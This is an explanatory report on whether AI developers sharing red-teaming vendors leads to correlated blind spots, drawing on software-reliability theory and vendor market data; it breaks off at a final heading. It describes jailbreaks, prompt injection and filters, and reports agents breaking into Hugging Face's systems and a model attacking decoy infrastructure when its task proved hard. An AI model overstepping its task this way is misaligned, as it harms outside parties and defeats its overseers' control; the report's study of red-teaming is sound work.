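# Shared Red-Teaming Vendors and Correlated Blind Spots Across AI Developers

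## What is red teaming, who does it, and what would a shared blind spot be?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful or unintended behaviour before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used "red teams" to probe classified computer systems. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security.

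A security red team tries to get into a network or a building, while an AI red team tries to get a model to produce something its developer does not want. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for academics, officials and companies (CSET, 2025). The participants broadly agreed that red teaming means adversarial testing and that nobody has yet established best practices for it.

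Developers do some red teaming themselves and hire outside vendors to do some of it, and some of those vendors work for several developers. If the same people attack every major model, they may overlook the same flaws in all of them. Whether this happens is an open question, and most of the evidence is indirect.

### What a tester does, and what counts as a finding

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers work with OpenAI. Before a session, the tester may get a description of the model and its safeguards, a list of priority risk areas, and a format for reporting. The tester may use the ordinary chat window, a programming interface for running prompts by script, or a screen that shows several answers side by side. The tester writes a prompt, reads the answer, and tries again with different wording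 or a longer conversation. When something goes wrong, the tester records the exchange, the category of harm, a severity rating, and the reasons for that rating.

Briefs range from completely open to very narrow. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China. One worked in a team of four at a large social media platform. Each member had a set of keywords to watch, and the team discussed only those keywords, so nobody was responsible for harms that matched none of them.

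Many findings are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Others are problems that arise without an adversary. For example, people testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a result counts. Soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model came out in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the company was disputing an alleged jailbreak of it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it released alongside details of the model's safeguards. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new scores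 zero, whatever else it does. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Two developers could classify identical transcripts differently, which makes counts of findings hard to compare.

### Where the findings go

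A single bad answer is of limited use to developers. They want to identify the failure class it belongs to, a group of failures with a common cause or form, so that finding one failure helps them find the others. For example, red teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened its defences against the whole category before launch.

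Staff first compare a finding with the developer's policies, and if no policy fits they may write one. They can then build an automated test from the testers' prompts. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to expand the red teamers' set of prompts and a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke the rules. Developers also use attacks in training. OpenAI trained its Astra model against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Developers use other findings to improve filters, which are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

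Testing can also delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure its defences still covered them. Anthropic went further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, though it did so because of the model's capabilities rather than a successful attack.

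A failure class that nobody reports leads to no new policy or regression test, and training will fix it only by luck. This is why coverage matters, where coverage is the share of relevant failure classes that testing has a real chance of finding. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody has a complete map of that surface, so nobody can tell what share of it a test has covered. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that a system has none. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that repeating the testing may not widen coverage if the developer keeps assembling the team in the same way.

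### Who the testers are

In-house staff know the system best and can start earliest. SecurityWeek reported that before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's own testers attacked its filters extensively, and an outside bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours followed. Kennedy and colleagues list the usual complaints about in-house teams: they know too much about the system, they favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would name, and their members are too alike.

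General contractors supply testers for whatever project a client brings. Ren and colleagues interviewed two people who do this work, and both said their field depends on the client or the project. One said furious managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

Vetted domain experts, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which works with Anthropic as an evaluator, bring knowledge that a contractor's general workforce lacks. Specialist evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are organisations that run expert tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far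 short of what the company had promised. Their complaint matters for coverage because evaluators can only find flaws in what they can access.

Government institutes sometimes get considerable access to a developer's systems. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models without some of their guardrails. It also let the institute see the reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

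Public competitions and bounties let in people developers wouldn't think to hire. Anthropic currently runs one on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. An autumn 2024 exercise with NIST, the US standards agency, was broader. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled.

Automated attackers are AI models that write and refine attacks on other models. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, now supplies both training material and tests. Eleven of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed expected a lot from automation but chose not to use the tools available to them.

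These kinds overlap in practice. Gray Swan, an outside company that tested Astra, develops automated tools and runs competitions. The attacks in its Astra benchmark came from one of its arenas.

### From shared suppliers to shared failures

A blind spot is a failure class that a given set of testers is very unlikely to find. It becomes a correlated blind spot when the testers of several developers all tend to miss it, more often than chance would produce. The argument that shared suppliers cause such blind spots has four links:

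1. Developers share suppliers.
2. Shared suppliers produce similar attacks.
3. Similar attacks leave the same failure classes untested.
4. Those failures then survive in several models at once.

Each link can fail on its own. For example, two developers may share a supplier but give it only a small part of the red teaming and leave the rest to their own staff and automated attackers.

Sharing a supplier may not make the attacks alike either, because the developer usually writes the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, from length to the definition of harm. The instructions for two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may have almost nothing in common.

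They then ran a simulation to see how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK institute and the Korean university KAIST, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One AI attacker followed these versions in 22,500 attacks on five models, using the same method throughout. Very broad and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

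So a contractor might attack quite differently when given a different brief, and unrelated contractors might attack in similar ways if they share one. But the main experiment used a language model as the attacker and measured how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show which kinds of failure human testers would miss.

Similar attacks by a contractor's staff leave a gap only if nobody else, such as a bounty hunter, tries what they missed. But some habits are common throughout the field. According to CSET, most exercises test a single model in isolation, so they cannot reveal failures that appear only when the model exchanges data with other services. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely draw on research into actual users. Habits like these could give every developer the same blind spot, even if no two shared a vendor.

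Finally, a flaw that nobody tested for may be absent anyway, or other work may remove it as a side effect. OpenAI kept some of its automated attackers out of Astra's training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models had. Two models might also share a flaw because they learned from similar text, regardless of who tested them, so a shared failure is weak evidence that their testers were to blame.

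No public study compares several developers' red-team findings by supplier, so nobody has tested this chain from end to end. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how open and checkable the safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. It reports similar safety regressions at Anthropic and OpenAI but does not trace them to particular testers. A proper comparison would face at least two obstacles. Companies publish few details of their testing, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions when attack success rates can measure a system's safety.

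### Blind spots and known vulnerabilities

In a shared blind spot, nobody looked. In a shared vulnerability, everybody knows about the problem and nobody has fixed it.

Developers could share a blind spot in languages they don't test. Suppose every developer's testers work only in English and a few other widely spoken languages. A model that refuses to give dangerous medical advice in English might give it in a language with fewer speakers, and no developer's testers would be able to notice. This example is hypothetical, but Majumdar and colleagues say that most testing covers only English. In late 2024, however, Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on bias across nine countries and their languages.

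Prompt injection is a shared vulnerability. Someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user. Developers test for this constantly but still have not solved it. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Simula, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Hiring different testers would do little to help, because the hard part is now fixing the vulnerability rather than finding it.

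A single incident can reveal a blind spot. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task proved too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted substantial attacks on the decoys 55.4% of the time. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest tasks, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But behaviour that frequent is easy to notice, so the earlier tests seem never to have set up the conditions for it. The next model, Astra, did not attack the decoys. The episode shows a gap at one developer and is not, by itself, evidence that others had the same gap.

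Confusing a shared vulnerability with a shared blind spot leads to bad inferences. If a well-known attack works on models from several developers, that is some evidence that the attack is hard to stop, but very little evidence that their testers overlooked anything.

### Who loses when failures coincide

Correlation does not make any single model worse. If two models each have ten undiscovered flaws, a customer who uses only one of them faces ten flaws whether the models share all ten or none.

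A shared blind spot hurts customers who were counting on the models to fail differently. A company may keep a second developer's model as a backup and need it at short notice. For example, Simula recounts that Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide after a US government directive. But the backup doesn't help if the company is switching because of a newly discovered flaw that both models share.

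The same applies when one model checks another. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, the Auto-review feature uses a second model to judge whether certain commands are safe and block those that are not. A customer could build a similar check with another developer's model, hoping to make it independent. If the two models share a failure, the reviewing model will allow the unsafe actions that result from it.

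People who never chose either model can also be harmed, since an attacker with one working technique could use it against services that run on different developers' models. A small advantage of shared flaws is that a developer who finds one can usefully warn all the others, which would not be true if each model had different flaws.

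## Why would two models tested by the same people keep the same flaws?

Some flaws are harder to find than others. If a pool of testers has trouble finding a flaw in one developer's model, they will probably have trouble finding it in another's, even if different people from the pool test each model and never share their findings. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying a different problem.

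N-version programming was meant to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write several programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system takes a majority vote or raises an alarm when they disagree. Knight and Leveson (1986) mention some early users in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways ran two for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

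If two rounds of red teaming each miss one flaw in ten, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both, provided the rounds miss flaws independently. People who rely on several rounds are tempted to assume that they do.

### Two rounds from one pool

Suppose two developers' models have the same flaw, and both developers hire from the same vendor pool, the set of people or tools they can reach through one supplier. The miss probability of flaw i, written θ(i), is the chance that a round of testing by this pool fails to find it. An obvious flaw might have a θ of 0.05 and an obscure one 0.95. For flaws in a blind spot, θ is close to 1.

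The average of θ over all the flaws, written E[θ], is the chance that one round misses a flaw picked at random. Suppose the two rounds have nothing in common except the pool they come from. For any particular flaw, the chance that both rounds miss it is θ(i) times θ(i). Averaging over all the flaws gives E[θ²], and by the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the value for two independent rounds, and Var(θ) measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. Variance cannot be negative, so on average two rounds from one pool never do better than two independent rounds, and they do equally well only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

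If one round of testing misses a flaw, the other round is more likely to have missed it too, even though the two rounds are independent for any given flaw. This is because nobody knows in advance which flaws are hard to find, and a miss in one round makes it more likely that the flaw is a hard one.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this formula for separately written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their θ was the proportion of programmers in a large population whose program would get a particular input wrong. They proved that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for essentially every input. If some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, the failures will be correlated even if the programmers never copy from each other.

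*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the idea to people who look for faults, which gave θ the meaning it has here. It describes a law of diminishing returns, in which a second round with the same method always finds fewer new faults than the first because some of what it finds is already known. When faults differ in difficulty, the second round finds even fewer new ones, because the remaining faults tend to be those the method is bad at finding.

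They also showed that the formula holds if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to weight flaws by the harm they do. A pool that finds dozens of trivial flaws but misses a few serious ones has a low miss rate by simple count but a high one when weighted by harm.

### Two pools with different strengths

The formula changes if the two rounds come from different pools. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's work to programs that teams develop by different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. Applied to testers from pools A and B, their result is

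E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are hard for pool A to find also tend to be hard for pool B. If those flaws tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two pools together miss fewer flaws than they would if their misses were independent.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of a model's flaws appear only in long conversations and the other half appear only in less common languages. Pool A's testers are good at long conversations, so they miss each flaw of the first kind with probability 0.1 and each flaw of the second kind with probability 0.9. For Pool B's testers, these probabilities are reversed. Each pool therefore misses half of all flaws on average.

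If one developer hires A and the other hires B, a flaw present in both models survives in both with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whichever class it belongs to. If both developers hire A for separate rounds, a conversation flaw survives in both models with probability 0.01 and a language flaw with probability 0.81, which averages 0.41. If survival in one model were independent of survival in the other, the probability would be 0.25.

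The overlap can be worse if the supplier runs the same test suite, meaning a fixed set of attacks, on both models. If the models respond to it in the same way, the suite exposes the flaw in both or in neither, so the flaw survives in both with probability 0.50.

| How the two developers test | Each developer's own miss rate | Flaw survives at both |
|---|---|---|
| Different pools | 0.50 | 0.09 |
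| Same pool, separate rounds | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Same pool, one identical test suite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each developer's own miss rate is the same in every row, so a developer that looked only at its own results couldn't tell which row applied to it and would have no selfish reason to care.

Popov and Littlewood (2004) explain in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* why a common test suite is worse than separate suites from the same source. Besides the variance in difficulty, luck in the choice of suite adds a second variance, because one suite may include an attack that exposes a given flaw while another doesn't. This luck is independent between developers who use separate suites, but shared by those who use a common one. In the example, shared luck adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for either class of flaw, which brings the total to 0.50, with 0.25 from independence, 0.16 from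 difficulty and 0.09 from luck.

Popov and Littlewood add that sharing other kinds of information could have a similar effect to sharing tests. If one programming team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the organisers send every team a clarification, the programs become more alike. If the clarification is wrong, every program ends up with the same mistake. A list of harms or attacks that circulates among red teams might have the same effect.

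### Sharing suppliers without sharing blind spots

Developers usually pay for more than one round of testing, which changes what they should worry about. Suppose each developer in the example can afford two rounds. One could use supplier A twice while the other uses supplier B twice, or both could use A once and B once.

| Rounds at each developer | Each developer's own miss rate | Flaw survives at both |
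|---|---|---|
| AA and AA | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| AA and BB | 0.41 | 0.0081 |
| AB and AB | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| AB and AB, with identical suites | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under AA and BB, the two developers use completely separate suppliers, while under AB and AB they use the same two. A shared flaw is equally likely to survive at both developers in either case, because two rounds from A and two from B must all miss it. Using both suppliers also cuts each developer's own miss rate from 0.41 to 0.09. So in this calculation sharing suppliers does no harm, provided that each developer uses several dissimilar suppliers and that the suppliers do fresh work for each client. If A and B both reuse their suites, a shared flaw is about eleven times as likely to survive at both developers, though still far less likely than if both developers had used A alone.

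Littlewood and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single program. If several methods of finding faults are equally good, the best plan is to spread the effort across all of them as evenly as possible. With five rounds to allocate among three methods, two rounds of A, one of B and two of C would beat three of A, one of B and one of C. This is a demanding condition, because the methods must be equally good when repeated and combined as well as in single rounds. If one supplier is much better than the others, hiring it twice may be better.

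A common suite can also make sense when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, a case Popov and Littlewood consider. If two suites already exist, it may be better to run both on both programs, even though this makes the programs more alike. In the two-pool example, suppose one developer has run A's suite and the other has run B's. If each then runs the other suite as well, the chance that a shared flaw survives at both developers stays at 0.09, while each developer's own miss rate falls from 0.50 to 0.09.

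By at least one natural measure, shared testing does not make two models more alike than they were before. *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs* (Bishop, 2015) examines the proportion of one program's faults that also occur in a second program. Suppose two programs have 100 faults each, 10 of them shared, and testing removes 90% of each program's faults. If testing removes faults in the same order from both programs, each ends up with 10 faults, of which about one is shared, so the proportion stays at a tenth. If it removes them in unrelated random orders, the expected number of shared faults is 0.1.

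Bishop's result holds only if testing removes mistakes in an order unrelated to how common they are. If testing removes the rare mistakes first and leaves the ones that many programmers make, the proportion of shared mistakes can rise. The same could happen with AI models if testers were good at finding faults peculiar to one model and bad at finding faults that all models have.

### Experiments with people

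All of this depends on the claim that the faults that are hard to find differ from one method to another. Littlewood and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to look for faults by reading code and the other half by running tests. The results cover 27 readers and 36 testers. Everyone examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight faults copied from faults found at real contractors.

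The two methods had quite different weaknesses. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another in the same program got past 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these percentages as estimates of θ and calculated how many faults various pairs would leave behind:

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
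| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if they missed faults independently | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair did better than independent failures would predict. In the first it was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still beat either matched pair. The participants worked alone, so the results for pairs come from the formulas. The experiment supports the claim that difficulty depends on the method, but it did not directly test pairing a reader with a tester on the same program.

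Pairing a tester with a reader does not always help. The faults in the same data were of two types, and a quarter of them were of the type that readers often missed. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if that share were half, two testers would leave 19.2% of the faults, and a tester and a reader would leave 19.4%. Testing would then be so much better than reading that adding a reader would no longer help, even though the two methods would still have opposite weaknesses.

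Grouping faults into types also makes the estimated miss rate too low. When Littlewood and colleagues treated all faults of one type as equally hard to find, they estimated that two readers would miss 20.7% of the faults across both programs, but the fault-by-fault data gave 24.4%. The two-pool example makes the same simplification, so real pools with those average miss rates would miss more flaws than the example shows when a developer used them repeatedly.

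In the best-known experiment in this field, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The students all had the same specification and instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared, an effect that Popov and Littlewood later modelled.

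Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed and 21 failed at least once, although some later accounts give 24 instead of 21. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

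Bishop draws on a later analysis of the same programs, which found 45 faults. Most occurred in only one program, but one kind of mistake may have occurred in seven. So a few common mistakes can cause many simultaneous failures, even in programs whose faults are mostly different.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had examined one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Rejecting it doesn't show that extra versions are useless. The amount of overlap between versions' failures can also vary. A later experiment by Cai and colleagues, with better-trained programmers and a more stable specification, produced far fewer simultaneous failures.

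### Experiments with programs written by AI

Language models have made these experiments much cheaper, and three studies from 2026 repeat them with AI writing the programs instead of people. Like Knight and Leveson's study, they measure whether separately written programs contain the same mistakes, which is only indirect evidence of whether testers overlook the same ones.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked each agent for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle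 that encloses three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs. Voting seems to have removed nearly every mistake that only one program made and left a single cluster of failures that many programs shared.

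The second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of tasks. It had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles, excluded programs that failed a few basic tests, and combined the rest by majority vote. The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a group of three did so 90% of the time. That improvement was only 43% of what would be expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five achieved 44% of the expected improvement.

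Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 0.27 of the expected gain, compared with 0.44 for groups drawn from different models. Changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. If red-teaming suppliers behaved the same way, hiring a second supplier would achieve much more than giving the first one a differently worded brief. That is far from certain, because these prompts all described the same problem, whereas red-teaming briefs can cover different kinds of harm.

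Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out what went wrong. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them had the same underlying fault. Counting distinct failures would have greatly overstated how different the programs were. Red-team reports could mislead in the same way, because transcripts from two suppliers might look unrelated but all belong to one failure class.

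Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or already dated models and none of the largest systems. Stronger models tended to overlap less with other models and were harder to improve on. The best pair reached a reliability of 0.97 voting together, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. A developer with one excellent supplier and one mediocre one could face a similar choice. But red-teamers don't vote, so a weak second team can waste money without cancelling a flaw that the first team has found.

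Pairs of programs that fail only if both members fail are a closer match for red teaming, because a flaw survives two rounds of testing only if both rounds miss it. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied such pairs in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They used thousands of old submissions to a programming contest site and thousands of programs by 14 language models, all solving the same three problems. Programs paired with others from the same source, whether human or AI, failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

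Pairs of programs with one human and one AI author usually did better than pairs with two human or two AI authors. On a problem about divisibility, with programs that each failed about once in 100,000 tries, pairing two human programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 212, pairing two AI programs cut it by 119, and a mixed pair cut it by 407. All of these fall far short of the factor of 100,000 expected if the programs failed independently. On another problem, some mixed pools did better than independent failures would predict. On three quarters of that problem's test cases, human programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial AI models failed about 2.5% of the time.

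The negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula can occur in practice, as it did between two very different kinds of author on one of three problems. Almeida and colleagues also warn that estimates for the most reliable programs can be misleading, because a single remaining type of fault may dominate the result.

### How many testers is a group worth?

Statisticians have a simple way of expressing the cost of correlation. Suppose n testers each make an estimate with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n−1)ρ). Independent testers would achieve the same precision if there were

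n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

of them, and this is the effective number of testers. Ten testers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of extra testers with that correlation would raise the figure above 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

The formula is useful as a warning against judging a red team by its headcount, but less useful for predicting how many flaws will survive. It describes the precision of an average, whereas a red team needs only one tester to find a flaw. In the two-pool example, the misses of two rounds from pool A have a correlation of 0.64, so by the formula, ten rounds are worth about 1.5 independent ones. But the chance that all ten rounds miss a flaw is 0.17, about the same as for 2.5 independent rounds. Further rounds from A would slowly reduce that chance towards zero, because each has a one in ten chance of finding even a language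 flaw, unless the flaw is one the pool can never find.

Eckhardt and Lee had a deeper objection to such summaries. They doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture the chance that programs fail together, because that chance probably varies from one input to the next. Two testing pools might agree closely on easy flaws and differ completely on hard ones, or the reverse. An average correlation would not distinguish between these cases, although they leave very different flaws behind.

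### Where red teaming differs from software testing

The theory treats flaws as separate things that can be counted. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) suggest defining a fault as the set of inputs that a successful fix turns from failures into successes. This works fairly well for a program, which generally fails every time it meets the same conditions until someone corrects it. But a language model may refuse a request and then comply with it a minute later, and retraining it to refuse one attack can change its answers to thousands of other prompts, including some that no tester has tried. How many flaws a model has, and whether another model has the same ones, therefore depends partly on how people group its failures.

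Fixes are also less reliable than the calculations so far assume, because those calculations treat every flaw that testers find as completely removed. Popov and Littlewood could do little more than set bounds on the effect of imperfect fixes. If fixing never adds new faults, the result lies between what perfect repair and no testing would give.

Who did the testing matters less when fixes are less reliable, as with prompt injection. The two-pool example can at least show the direction of this effect. Suppose each developer's fix independently works only half the time. After one round of testing each, a shared flaw survives at both developers with probability 0.60 if they use the same pool and 0.52 if they use different pools. With perfect fixes, the probabilities were 0.41 and 0.09.

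Testers also learn from one job to the next, while the theory assumes that each round is a fresh draw from the pool. If a contractor finds a flaw at one developer and is free to try the same attack on the next client's model, the second developer benefits. In the example, the second developer's miss rate with pool A would fall from 0.50 to 0.41 if every such attack worked again. The chance of the flaw surviving at both developers would stay at 0.41, because remembering past successes doesn't help with flaws the contractor missed. Remembering past failures could do harm, because a contractor who gives up on a line of attack that found nothing last time will miss the same flaws again. In the extreme case, separate rounds become as bad as running an identical test suite on both models.

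A pool's miss probabilities also depend on the brief, as the simulation by Feffer and colleagues suggested. In the example's terms, one company may count as two pools if it works from two different briefs, and two companies may count as one pool if they work from the same brief.

The calculations also assume that both models already have the flaw. How often two models share a flaw depends on how developers build them, and the correlated errors that models make on question-answering tests are one source of evidence. A larger gap is that the miss probabilities are unknown. The railway researchers could measure theirs because they had planted the faults and knew how many there were. Red teams don't know how many flaws a model has, so they would have to estimate what they missed from other evidence, such as how much separate teams' findings overlap.

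## How many AI developers depend on the same vendors and evaluators?

The largest AI developers use some of the same vendors and evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all bought from Surge AI and Mercor, two American companies that recruit people to write and judge training data. All four also took part in a single assessment by METR in early 2026. No developer publishes its testing hours by supplier, so it is unknown how much of their red teaming comes from any one supplier.

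### Who buys from whom

Data vendors began by paying people to label text and images. They now also sell expert answers, ratings of models' answers, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks and get feedback. Some also sell red teaming. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, Surge has offered to have its annotators try to make an agent break its safety and security guidelines and then advise the client on fixes.

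The table lists the customers named by Contrary Research or in press reports. Most of the revenue figures come from Contrary Research and are best treated as estimates. Mercor's figure comes from financial documents that The Information saw.

| Vendor | Reported customers among AI developers | Latest reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI; OpenAI until 2025; Cohere until 2023 | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
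| Scale AI | Meta, which owns 49%; OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI until 2025 | $870 million in 2024 |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab; Meta until 2026 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Handshake | AI developers, not named | $1 billion a year at its 2026 rate |
| micro1 | AI developers, not named | $500 million a year at its August 2026 rate |
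| Turing | OpenAI, from 2022 | about $300 million a year |
| Invisible | OpenAI | not reported |

The list is certainly incomplete. Surge works under non-disclosure agreements and hires through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website never mentions Surge.

These vendors depend on a few buyers for their revenue. The Information found that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products build on. Mercor's revenue in those six months was 70% higher than in all of 2025. Meta's $150 million in spending at Surge in 2024 would have been an eighth of Surge's revenue.

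Developers sometimes share a vendor's tests as well as its workers. Surge publishes a benchmark called GDP.pdf, which tests how well a model reasons about documents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cited it when they released models in mid-2026. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, but both developers ran the same test, and in the theory this kind of sharing does the most to make failures coincide.

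### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors also supply Chinese developers. Forbes reported an estimate that China's six biggest labs together spend roughly $500 million a year on American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got this second-hand estimate from two entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

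EconoTimes also describes an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that connected nine vendors with work for Chinese labs. The nine include Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, so four of the seven vendors in the table may have customers in both countries. ChinaTalk cautioned that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by vendor. EconoTimes identifies some of the purchases as reinforcement-learning environments but none as red teaming.

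Only about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from Chinese labs, according to a summary of the Forbes article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. But Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. AfterQuery, another vendor on ChinaTalk's list, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government could use existing law to stop such sales, which would leave American and Chinese developers with fewer suppliers in common.

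How vendors fill these orders may matter more than who places them. Forbes described standardised datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Nobody has reported that vendors sell red-team prompts this way, but if they did, customers who thought they were buying separate rounds of testing would be getting the same test suite.

### Why revenue is a poor guide to red teaming

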